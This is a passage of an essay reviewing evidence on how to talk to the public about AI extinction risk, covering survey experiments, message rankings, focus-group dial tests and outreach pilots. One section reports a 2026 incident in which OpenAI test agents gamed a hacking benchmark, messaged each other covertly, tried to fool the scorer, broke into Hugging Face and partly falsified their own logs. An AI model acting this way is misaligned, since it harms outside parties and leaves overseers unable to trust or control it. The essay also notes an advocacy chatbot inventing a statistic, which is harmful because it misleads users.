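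### Which claim comes first

Most of these experiments gave each group different content, so they can't show the effect of order. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, for instance, saw only one kind of headline, so nobody read about biased software and then extinction. To test the organisers' advice, researchers would have to give everyone the same two passages in random order. With about 1,570 people assigned to each order, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. They would also have to let people stop reading and count how many did.

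Experiments of this kind on AI seem to be very rare, and the clearest example predates ChatGPT. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. They told some that AI could "solve many of the world's problems", some that it "could spell the end of humanity", and some neither. Another 473 read both sentences in random order, and their support for AI was about the same whichever came first.

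This test was too small to reveal much about order. The difference between reading only the hopeful sentence and reading only the frightening one was 0.17 standard deviations. If about half of the 473 people saw each order, the test had slightly less than an even chance of detecting an order effect that large. It also compared hope with extinction, whereas the organisers want to know whether a small danger should come before a large one, and it measured support for AI rather than belief in the warning.

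The extinction sentence alone had no clear effect. Support for AI averaged 2.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.50 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures of film villains, including a Terminator robot. The pictures alone made no difference, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the extinction sentence. There is no sign that the pictures weakened the warning, as they should have if thinking of the *Terminator* films made people dismiss it.

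The table sets out what each experiment can contribute.

| Experiment | Effect of extinction content | Follow-up | Behaviour | Random order of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe | None reported | Petition question, results not discussed | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Worse view of AI; unclear on loss of control | None | Not measured | No |
| Bingaman and colleagues | No clear effect on support for AI | None | Not measured | Yes, hope and extinction |
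| Mock news articles, 2024 | Not tested | None reported | Not measured | No |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Not tested | None reported | Not measured | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Not tested | About two months | Real petitions, not linked to the statements | No |

None of the experiments that tested extinction content found that it backfired on average. The Harvard talk on extinction points the same way, but it had no random assignment and no comparison group that heard a milder talk. The audience's estimates also rose less than the jump in the median from 50% to 70% suggests. The 89 people who answered both surveys chose from bands 20 points wide, so the median could only move in large steps. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

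What people hear after the warning may also matter. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of Americans. Its organisers called it "small and scrappy" and were confused by the results. One reader noticed that adding counterarguments reversed the effect, and suggested following each counterargument with a reply. This fits O'Keefe's finding on unanswered objections, which listeners may hear from a sceptical friend soon after a talk.

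## Message rankings and focus groups run by professionals

Campaigners who need a message quickly seldom run experiments like these. They pay researchers to ask the public which messages appeal most, or to play a script to a focus group and watch where it loses people. A message survey in October 2025 ranked extinction last. A focus group test in the summer of 2026 found that both conservatives and liberals would take a warning about catastrophe seriously, provided they had first heard about a real incident.

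### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of about the same length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

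They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people give nearly everything a high mark.

Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, or 60 showings, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person on average and roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample. The two clicks on each screen settle five of the six possible comparisons, because the winner beats the other three messages and the loser falls behind the two in the middle. Over 15 screens, that makes 75 comparisons per person.

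The simplest way to score a message is to take the share of its showings in which people picked it as best and subtract the share in which they picked it as worst. A hypothetical message that people picked as best 30% of the time and as worst 20% of the time would score +10. Trippenbach and colleagues seem to score messages similarly, since they treat zero as meaning that people picked a message as best and as worst about equally often.

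| Theme | Overall result | Groups in which it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
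| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues write that existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics". In their detailed results, however, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among the youngest adults. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an EA Forum post by someone who works in communications for nonprofits, repeats the stronger claim that the theme came last in every group.

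The exception matters to student clubs because they mostly recruit people aged 18 to 24. But it could be a fluke, since that age group makes up about 12% of American adults, and a sample that matched the population would have included only about 125 of them. A rank of fourth out of six is also still in the bottom half.

### From a ranking to a strategy

The ranking can't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", because MaxDiff measures only how messages compare with one another. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages are excellent. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 20% would sign after reading about extinction and 25% after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it doubled the number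 of signatures. The ranking would also look the same if none of the messages changed what people did.

Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly, as the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' experiment showed. Trippenbach and colleagues found a particular reason to doubt their winning theme, jobs. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs might therefore win every on-screen comparison but lead readers to retrain rather than act politically.

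Each theme was represented by only three messages. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one message, a personal story that began "AI was a good therapist until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have had a similar effect on that theme. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. That may be right for jobs and children, which did well whatever the tactic. But a large sample can't make up for having so few messages per theme. Surveying more people would measure reactions to the three extinction messages more precisely, but it wouldn't show how people would react to a fourth.

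Another American test shows how much the wording and the question can matter. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports voters' agreement with statements about AI by prominent people. One of the most popular said that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves to install "a rich and powerful elite". Its theme, inequality, did badly in the MaxDiff study. Perhaps the statement was better written, or perhaps people readily agree that elites are taking over without wanting to contact their representative about it.

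A message with a low average score can still appeal strongly to a minority. If one person in ten always picked the extinction message as the most compelling, and everyone else picked it as the least compelling half the time, it would score −35 and probably finish last. A campaign that needs a majority of voters should drop it, but it would suit a student club that wants to recruit that one person in ten.

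The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wanted evidence for a campaign strategy. They chose the themes and the wording, and they present the result as validating an argument they had already made. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test with other sentences, though I wouldn't assume they rigged it. They write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so the result went against their own experience.

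Michael Wilkinson's *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised, preregistered trial that the research organisation Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who were ready to act.

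Extinction came last in both countries, which makes it less likely that the American result was due to three bad sentences. Jobs led the American ranking but scored well below the environment in Britain, and the American test had no environmental theme. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since Wilkinson reports that anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers during a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers all the harms together. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the funding proposal for the lab's message experiments, lists the risk that messages which work in a controlled setting won't mobilise anyone outside it.

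Neither ranking tests the order in which a conversation raises its points. MaxDiff respondents saw four unconnected sentences at a time, so they judged any line about extinction without build-up. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend building up to such risks. They want campaigns to begin with harms people recognise and then press for broad rules, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this could stall at shallow measures like age limits on chatbots. Their ranking supports beginning with familiar harms, but the rest of the plan depends on people following the speaker from jobs to much stranger risks.

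### A script that starts near and goes further

Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for businesses and advocacy campaigns, tried something much closer to a whole conversation. It held dial tests on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen, then discuss what they heard. Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group* compares the technique to a microscope because it shows reactions sentence by sentence. The firm sells dial tests, but the advantage is real, because measuring responses from moment to moment avoids relying on what people remember afterwards (Lawson, 2020, *Do touch that dial*). An organiser who hears only the argument at the end of a talk has no such record of when the audience began to react badly.

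The script that Engagious came to recommend has four stages.

1. **Current problems:** lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** an OpenAI model that escaped its sealed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat to humans.
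4. **Government action:** specific rules, on the grounds that the companies are not taking safety seriously.

The volunteer who replied to the Rochester post gave similar advice, and Engagious had expected this approach to work. Its hypothesis before the research was that a speaker should begin with people's present concerns, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation.

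In the first round, the approach fell short at the third stage. Participants supported the proposed rules, but the script did not make a plausible case for worrying about catastrophe. Its argument there was that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

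### Company leaders as messengers

Advocates have reason to quote these men, who know the technology and profit from it. A warning from someone who profits from a product ought to carry extra weight, as a tobacco executive's warning about cigarettes would. But critics such as Serazio hear these warnings as advertising, and other listeners may wonder why someone who believes AI is dangerous keeps building it.

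Conservatives were harder to convince even though Republicans were more likely than any other political group to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 35% of Republicans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 41% a year earlier, compared with 27% of Americans overall. General distrust of business therefore doesn't explain the conservatives' resistance. Perhaps people who expect companies to behave responsibly see less to fear. Or perhaps the conservatives objected to these three men in particular, or to being asked to take anyone's word for it.

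Some people on the left are also suspicious of the warnings. A commenter under Wilkinson's post called extinction risk "massively overblown" and refused to join a movement focused solely on it, partly because they thought it would help AI companies with their "marketing hype". The commenter said the view that the risk is overblown is dominant on left-wing social media, though the liberals in the dial groups evidently didn't all share it.

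For student organisers, age may matter more than party. Gallup found that trust in how businesses use AI had fallen from 30% to 20% in a year among adults under 30, and that the share with no trust at all had risen from 29% to 41%. Trusting how businesses use AI is not quite the same as trusting their leaders to tell the truth about its dangers, but chief executives still seem a poor choice of people to quote to students.

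Changing the speaker may not help much by itself. In an online experiment on messages about AI's energy use, the economist Abel Brodeur found very little difference between messages delivered by a scientist and by a journalist. Neither speaker had a company to promote, so the experiment doesn't rule out a penalty for people who do. But it suggests that the weakness in the first round may have been the argument more than the men, since "Experts are worried" gives a sceptic nothing to examine.

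### The Hugging Face incident

Between the two rounds, details emerged of a case that sceptics could examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

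OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program by a specified route and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

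Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, which about 700 agents joined. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to evade. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

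For the second round, Engagious replaced Musk, Altman and Amodei with a simple account of the break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture or scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

People also started bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Those who did were taking the danger more seriously, although the theory that science fiction makes people dismiss AI risk would predict the opposite. In the new script, the speaker openly admitted that the subject sounds like Hollywood. This may have helped, because the comparison was less effective as an objection once the speaker had made it.

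The incident can connect the two halves of a talk because it has already happened, like biased hiring software, and is also an example of specification gaming, the behaviour the Rochester organiser wanted to start from. The agents attacked an outside company while trying to get a passing score. A speaker can then introduce the alignment problem in a sentence or two by asking what a far more capable system might do in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

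The story is easy to oversell, though. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were trying to hurt anyone, and a break-in at a software company is far less serious than human extinction. The Engagious summary describes one "model" escaping, whereas METR describes hundreds of agents running on several models, which is harder to explain and arguably more worrying. An honest version would tell listeners that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. That detail may make the story less frightening to some people, but it also explains why researchers worry about systems without malice.

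The participants heard the story before most of these details were public. One of the investigators recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started work a week before OpenAI disclosed key facts in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. That places the talk in early August, between the two rounds. OpenAI's own findings and the independent reports were released on 26 August, six days after the last session, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

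### Whether the order did the work

The second round fits the advice to start with familiar concerns and move to more distant ones. People heard about jobs and children, then the break-in, then catastrophe, and they found the catastrophe believable. But the first round was also meant to start with present concerns, and its last step failed with conservatives. If both scripts followed that order, the order can't explain why their results differed. Perhaps a speaker needs a real case to connect the familiar harms to the strange one, and early agreement about jobs isn't enough. No group heard the break-in or the extinction claim first, so either opening might have worked just as well.

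Engagious can't be sure that the break-in made the difference, because other parts of the script changed too. Engagious dropped the three company leaders and added the admission about Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which users of AI didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Two weeks of news had also gone by. Any of these changes could have made the August groups friendlier, as could chance differences in who turned up. Playing the July script to a randomly chosen half of the August groups would have removed most of this uncertainty.

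The published summary gives no group sizes or dial scores, so it's unclear what "sizable" means. Focus groups are also small and often unrepresentative. In Tech Policy Press' *Here come the synthetic voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley points out that focus groups have tended to leave out the poor and the rich and to include too many white, middle-class and educated people. Engagious has held its sessions online since 2020, which lets people from different regions join the same group but doesn't make the group a random sample.

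Discussion also complicates the results, because one horrified person can make horror seem like the normal response. The dials help because they record what people think before they hear from the others. But without the scores, a reader can't tell whether the effect showed up on the dials or mainly in the conversation.

Even a clear result in a focus group can mislead a campaign. The LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field experiment that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff with advertisements for local talks by the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Urgent, directive advertisements did better than polite invitations, although earlier focus groups had suggested otherwise. People who have agreed to discuss a message may judge it quite differently from people who see it while scrolling.

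The MaxDiff study and the dial tests are compatible. A listener can rank a bare sentence about extinction below one about jobs and still come to find extinction plausible after ten minutes and a good example. The ten months between the studies may also matter, since nobody could have cited the Hugging Face incident in October 2025.

### Rules that people would accept anyway

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Under the measures in the final script, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would have to report serious incidents and build in a "kill switch", the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

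A campaign that only wants one of these laws may therefore not need the third stage of the script, though a club looking for future alignment researchers still would. The result also doesn't show how firm the support would be once opponents began to spend money. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script that promised miracles in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe much of it, but a real opponent might choose better arguments, such as the cost of compliance.

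Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted government regulation grudgingly and responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the rules would work because they expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" These doubts concern whether the remedy works, which is the kind of efficacy that mattered in Bigsby and Albarracín's review.

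Some conservative men instead objected that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. An organiser who assumed this audience would reject such an agreement as too ambitious would have left out the proposal that addressed their objection.

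## Small tests and guides made by outreach organisers

Few organisers can pay for a dial test, but some have run small tests of their own. Noah Wilson had spent months telling friends and relatives about catastrophic AI risks and found it hard to make people take them seriously. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a 2025 pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about those risks.

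### Four short readings

The first text listed experts who worry about AI. The second explained that AI systems take their goals literally, and that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The third began with superintelligence. It compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell the honest candidates from the flatterers and schemers. The fourth was a story in which AI systems gradually take over businesses and governments.

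Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson recruited the other 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for $125.71 in total. After reading the text, people said whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks, and Wilson scored their answers from −1 (less concerned) through 0 (no change) to 3 (much more concerned). The survey took about three minutes on average, including the reading.

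| Text | More concerned | Less concerned | Much more concerned | Average shift | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert views | 80% | 0% | 24% | 1.52 | 1:37 |
| Literal goals | 72% | 4% | 16% | 1.24 | 3:05 |
| Superintelligence analogy | 80% | 4% | 8% | 1.36 | 3:11 |
| Gradual loss of control | 84% | 0% | 36% | 1.88 | 4:11 |

Overall, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned, and Wilson concluded that public concern is easy to influence. The study is too weak to support that conclusion, because it had no control group and asked people to judge their own change of mind instead of recording their views before and after. The question also offered three answers for being more concerned and only one for being less concerned. Because readers were asked about their concern just after reading a warning, they could also guess which answer the researcher hoped for.

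These problems affect all four texts about equally, so the comparison between them is more informative. The percentages are all multiples of four, so each text had 25 readers. The story's lead over the superintelligence analogy, 84% to 80%, is therefore one person. The gap in the average shift is larger because nine readers of the story became much more concerned, compared with two of the analogy.

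Wilson tested whether the four averages differed by more than chance would explain, and the p-value of 0.179 was well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the texts in pairs showed no significant differences either. If someone compared only the nine and the two, the gap would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.04, but it is the largest of six such gaps and nobody had predicted it.

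A larger study might settle the matter. Wilson reports an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228. Cohen's f compares the spread of the four averages with the spread of answers among people who read the same text, so it would be zero if every text had alarmed its readers equally. It therefore doesn't support Wilson's conclusion that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. If the true value is 0.228, a study needs roughly 215 people, or about 54 for each text, to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and with 100 people the chance was less than half.

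Even 215 people are probably too few. The averages of small groups differ by chance, so four equally good texts would have produced an f of around 0.17 in a study of this size. A standard correction for chance differences reduces Wilson's figure to about 0.14, and detecting an effect that small would take around 550 people.

The pilot is more useful as a check for backfire. The analogy is one of the few tested texts that mention superintelligence in the first sentence. Only one of its 25 readers became less concerned, none became less supportive of regulating AI, and 76% became more supportive. With so few readers, the true rate of backfire could still be as high as 20%. The study also didn't measure whether anyone felt annoyed or belittled, and people whom Prolific pays to finish a survey can't easily quit partway through.

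The story is closer to what advocates of a mild opening recommend, because it starts with real chatbots misbehaving and ends with AI systems in charge of everything. But its readers also spent a minute longer on the survey, and a story may hold people's attention better than an analogy, so its higher average can't be credited to the order of its claims. Wilson hoped to test next whether reading one text makes people more receptive to another, which is close to what organisers need to know, but moved on to running public workshops.

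Wilson had often won people over in conversation by explaining how AI takes its goals literally, but the text on that subject came last of the four in the survey. This may be chance, or Wilson may have given the explanation to people who had just asked why a machine would ever want to harm anyone, which the survey respondents hadn't asked.

### When people have to give a number

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who were writing up arguments about AI risk for the AI Impacts wiki, tested eleven of them on the public. They ran four polls with about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each participant estimated how likely advanced AI is to wipe out humanity or take away its power, a figure known in the field as p(doom). Participants then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again.

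In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and twelve didn't change it, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it (roughly 100 people against 75), a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Grace and Young didn't randomise who saw the counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed to the reversal.

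One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed to show AI might threaten humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising p(doom) but third for being compelling. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* defended the participants, saying that it is a compelling argument that AI will make music. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. An organiser whose feedback forms ask whether a talk was compelling may therefore learn very little about how it affected anyone's beliefs.

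The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom). This may be partly because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. Participants' estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them would have had to lower theirs to agree with the experts. Wilson's text on expert views also mentioned a 5% chance, and 80% of its readers said they were more concerned. The same fact can make people more worried and also lower their estimate, if they had never thought about that estimate until someone asked for it.

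People's answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range. Those who clicked buttons gave substantially lower estimates, perhaps because choices such as "less than 1%" made a low answer seem normal. Those who used the slider changed their estimate more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Clubs that measure p(doom) in different ways therefore can't compare their results.

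Longer material seems to have had a larger effect in some older tests. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023. Its *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the largest rise, 11 points, followed a Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Another Time article on the danger raised the average by only about 4 points.

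The blunt article apparently didn't make most readers more resistant to its argument. But only 50 people read each piece, there was no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after an article may feel they ought to have learned something. These tests and the AI Impacts polls also predate the 2026 shift in opinion, so they are poor guides to the views newcomers now start with.

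### A chatbot that takes objections

Mikhail Samin of the AI Governance and Safety Institute talked about extinction from AI with people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, and noticed that he could usually tell from their questions which part of the argument they were missing. The institute built a chatbot to supply the missing parts. It opens with extinction by inviting users to explain why AI probably *won't* kill everyone, then responds to the doubts they raise.

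Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, reported 24 user ratings of a bot, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46 out of 10. The bot asked "How helpful was this?" on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". This scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion, since people can find an explanation very helpful without changing their minds. One user gave a zero, explaining that they already agreed. Some AI safety researchers gave good ratings, although they presumably had no doubts for the bot to remove.

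Nevertheless, AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a page aimed at donors, presents the average rating as evidence that users moved "nearly halfway" to a completely changed mind. Nobody had asked the users what they believed beforehand, so the ratings can't show whether their views changed. Samin was more careful in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion and worried that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't.

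More seriously, a commenter there found that the bot had given dead links and quoted a 69% figure that was not in the paper it cited. Samin replied that the site warns users about invented links and that most conversations are about the arguments, not surveys. But a newcomer who catches an advocate inventing a statistic has good reason to distrust the advocate's other claims. Another commenter asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin thought the bot worked because its arguments were sound, but kept its instructions private in case someone adapted them to argue for falsehoods.

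In the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, one reader felt on guard as soon as the site opened, because it was so clearly meant to convince them of something. Brehm's theory would predict this reaction, which the reader attributed more to the site's manner than to its subject. They suggested asking people about their beliefs first. Samin didn't want to mislead users with a site that feigned interest in their opinions.

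The same team has tested advertisements on Reddit that explain the risk of extinction. According to its page on Manifund, 3–5% of people who saw the advertisements clicked on them, about ten times the platform's benchmark, at around 10 cents a click. About 75% of the votes on them were upvotes, while most advertisements on Reddit get more downvotes than upvotes. So strangers can respond well to a message about extinction. However, Reddit doesn't show advertisements to a random sample, and people who find the idea silly may scroll past without voting. The team acknowledges it doesn't know how far people change their minds in the long run.

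### Debates, talks and library workshops

A few months after the British government's AI summit of November 2023, organisers held a debate about AI risk with the EA society at University College London. Between 60 and 70 people came, about ten times the usual attendance. The organisers thought the reason was that debates are more fun to watch than lectures. When a participant asked who thought AI was an existential risk, about two thirds of the audience raised their hands. The organisers roughly estimated that fewer than a quarter had read anything about AI safety and perhaps a fifth had heard of effective altruism.

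A show of hands is a weak measure, because people can see how their neighbours vote and because those who find the subject ridiculous probably didn't come. The turnout is more interesting. A debate raises extinction from the start but also gives sceptics a speaker to support, so nobody has to feel pressured. The speakers agreed that misuse of AI was serious and that regulation was important. In conversations afterwards, the organisers found that the danger of people using AI to make biological weapons had been especially persuasive. Similarly, in the AI Impacts polls, arguments about people doing harm with AI raised p(doom) more than arguments about AI as a rival species.

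The Harvard talk on extinction offers a better record of how newcomers responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, of the 15 audience members who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, six kept it the same and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers heard a 13-minute talk by Soares, followed by a much longer conversation in which the host put objections to him.

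But 40 people answered the survey before the event and not the one after it. Some may have had to leave early or been unable to find the link. Others may have left because they disliked what they heard. Organisers worry most about these listeners, and a survey of people who stay to the end misses them.

The AI Safety Awareness Foundation, also known as the AI Safety Awareness Project, takes a milder approach with audiences that haven't come to hear about extinction. Its *AI Safety Workshop Series April 27* (2025) advertises free 90-minute sessions with a short talk, live demonstrations and forecasting exercises. Its 2026 invitation to a talk at a South Carolina library, *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?*, gives the topics as jobs, crime and whether people will fall in love with AI assistants.

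By January 2026 the AI Safety Awareness Project had run more than 50 workshops for libraries, reaching over 1,000 patrons. Its training slides for librarians, *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), begin with what AI is and then cover AI's energy and water use, bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power. They then turn to how quickly AI is improving, and only then to superintelligence and the possibility that AI will design ever better versions of itself. In the forecasting exercises, people guess, for instance, what share of Americans will know someone targeted by an AI-enabled scam by the end of 2028, before seeing other forecasters' answer. Working out an answer for themselves should make people feel less pushed than being told to agree would.

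An early slide lists loss of control among the problems AI could bring, so the audience can tell where the talk is going. Seattle Public Library's *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025) is similarly open. Its title is gentle, but the reading list that the library passes on from the project includes Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so anyone who read the whole announcement had a fair idea of what worries the organisers most.

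The slides also prepare librarians for common questions, such as whether people could just turn AI off and whether it would be better to focus on the harm it does now. Another common response is that AI isn't a big deal because it makes mistakes. This is a problem for the Rochester club's pitch, which opened with AI's mistakes.

Libraries kept inviting the project. In April 2026 it held a week of events in Hawaii with more than ten local partners, including a session for *kūpuna*, or elders (AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week* (2026)). The project's attendance figures show that an event with a mild title can fill a room, but they do not measure what people believed afterwards or whether a weirder title would have kept them away.

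### One argument in plain words

Organisers can get help with wording from *How to discuss AI Risks*, a short guide by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It has six rules: start from values the listener shares, avoid jargon, refer to real incidents, speak naturally rather than from a script, listen first, and leave people with some hope. It suggests saying "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment".

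The guide's two-sentence core case is that many experts expect AI far smarter and more powerful than humans to arrive soon, and that we may well be unable to control it. It advises speakers to establish some common ground before they bring up superintelligence, but doesn't advise hiding it. The guide cites no tests of its rules, though its advice on jargon and on hope agrees with the experiments on those subjects.

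To see what the rules do to an argument, take a technical paragraph that covers the same ground as Wilson's second text:

> Capable agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, including acquiring resources, improving themselves and preserving their goals. An AI system designing a nuclear power plant would have an incentive to acquire more compute and avoid shutdown, even if its objective didn't include its own survival. Constraints could in principle prevent this, but specification gaming in current systems suggests that adequate ones are hard to specify. A misaligned superintelligence could therefore pose an existential risk.

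A speaker who followed the guide might say this instead:

> We all want machines to do what we meant. That is already hard. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that should have been taking a hacking test broke into another company to find out how the test's scoring worked. If we asked a far more powerful AI to design a power station, it might take more computers without asking, because they would help. It couldn't finish the job if we switched it off, so it might try to stop us, even though it doesn't care whether it lives. Many experts think AI far smarter than people is coming soon, and we may not be able to control it. If we can't, it could kill everyone. Governments could make companies show that their systems are safe before releasing them.

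The plain version is 50% longer and no milder, because it names the outcome that "existential risk" describes abstractly. It also leaves out several things.

- **Generality.** The technical paragraph claims that almost any goal leads to the same dangerous behaviour. The plain one mentions only a power station, so a listener may conclude that we shouldn't let AI design power stations. Adding "The same goes for almost any big job" would repair this.
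- **Goal preservation.** A system that protects its goals will resist people who try to correct them. Without this step, a listener can reasonably ask why engineers wouldn't fix the machine once it misbehaved.
- **A concession.** The technical version admits that the right constraints could prevent the problem. The plain one says only that we may not be able to control the machine, which hides a point on the other side.
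- **Outcomes short of death.** "It could kill everyone" leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, and the guide's alternative, "worst-case outcomes", could mean almost anything.

The rewrite added a real incident, but its placement makes it seem to support more of the argument than it does. The agents weren't resisting being switched off, so a careful speaker would make clear that this part of the argument is a prediction.

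The guide's advice to listen first also needs care. It suggests that people who worry about unemployment often fear losing control over their lives, which leads naturally to the topic of human disempowerment, but sometimes they are worried about paying the rent. The guide's examples of hope also need checking, because they include testing by the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed and gave a new mission in 2025.

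### A trial of which claim comes first

Most clubs can't recruit the roughly 3,000 people needed to detect a very small effect of order. But an organiser choosing between two openings may only care about a difference large enough to notice. A trial with 800 people, 400 for each order, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

1. **Write two passages of about 150 words.** One describes familiar harms such as scams and lost jobs, and the other explains that superintelligence might kill everyone. Each has to make sense without the other, so neither can begin with "Even worse".
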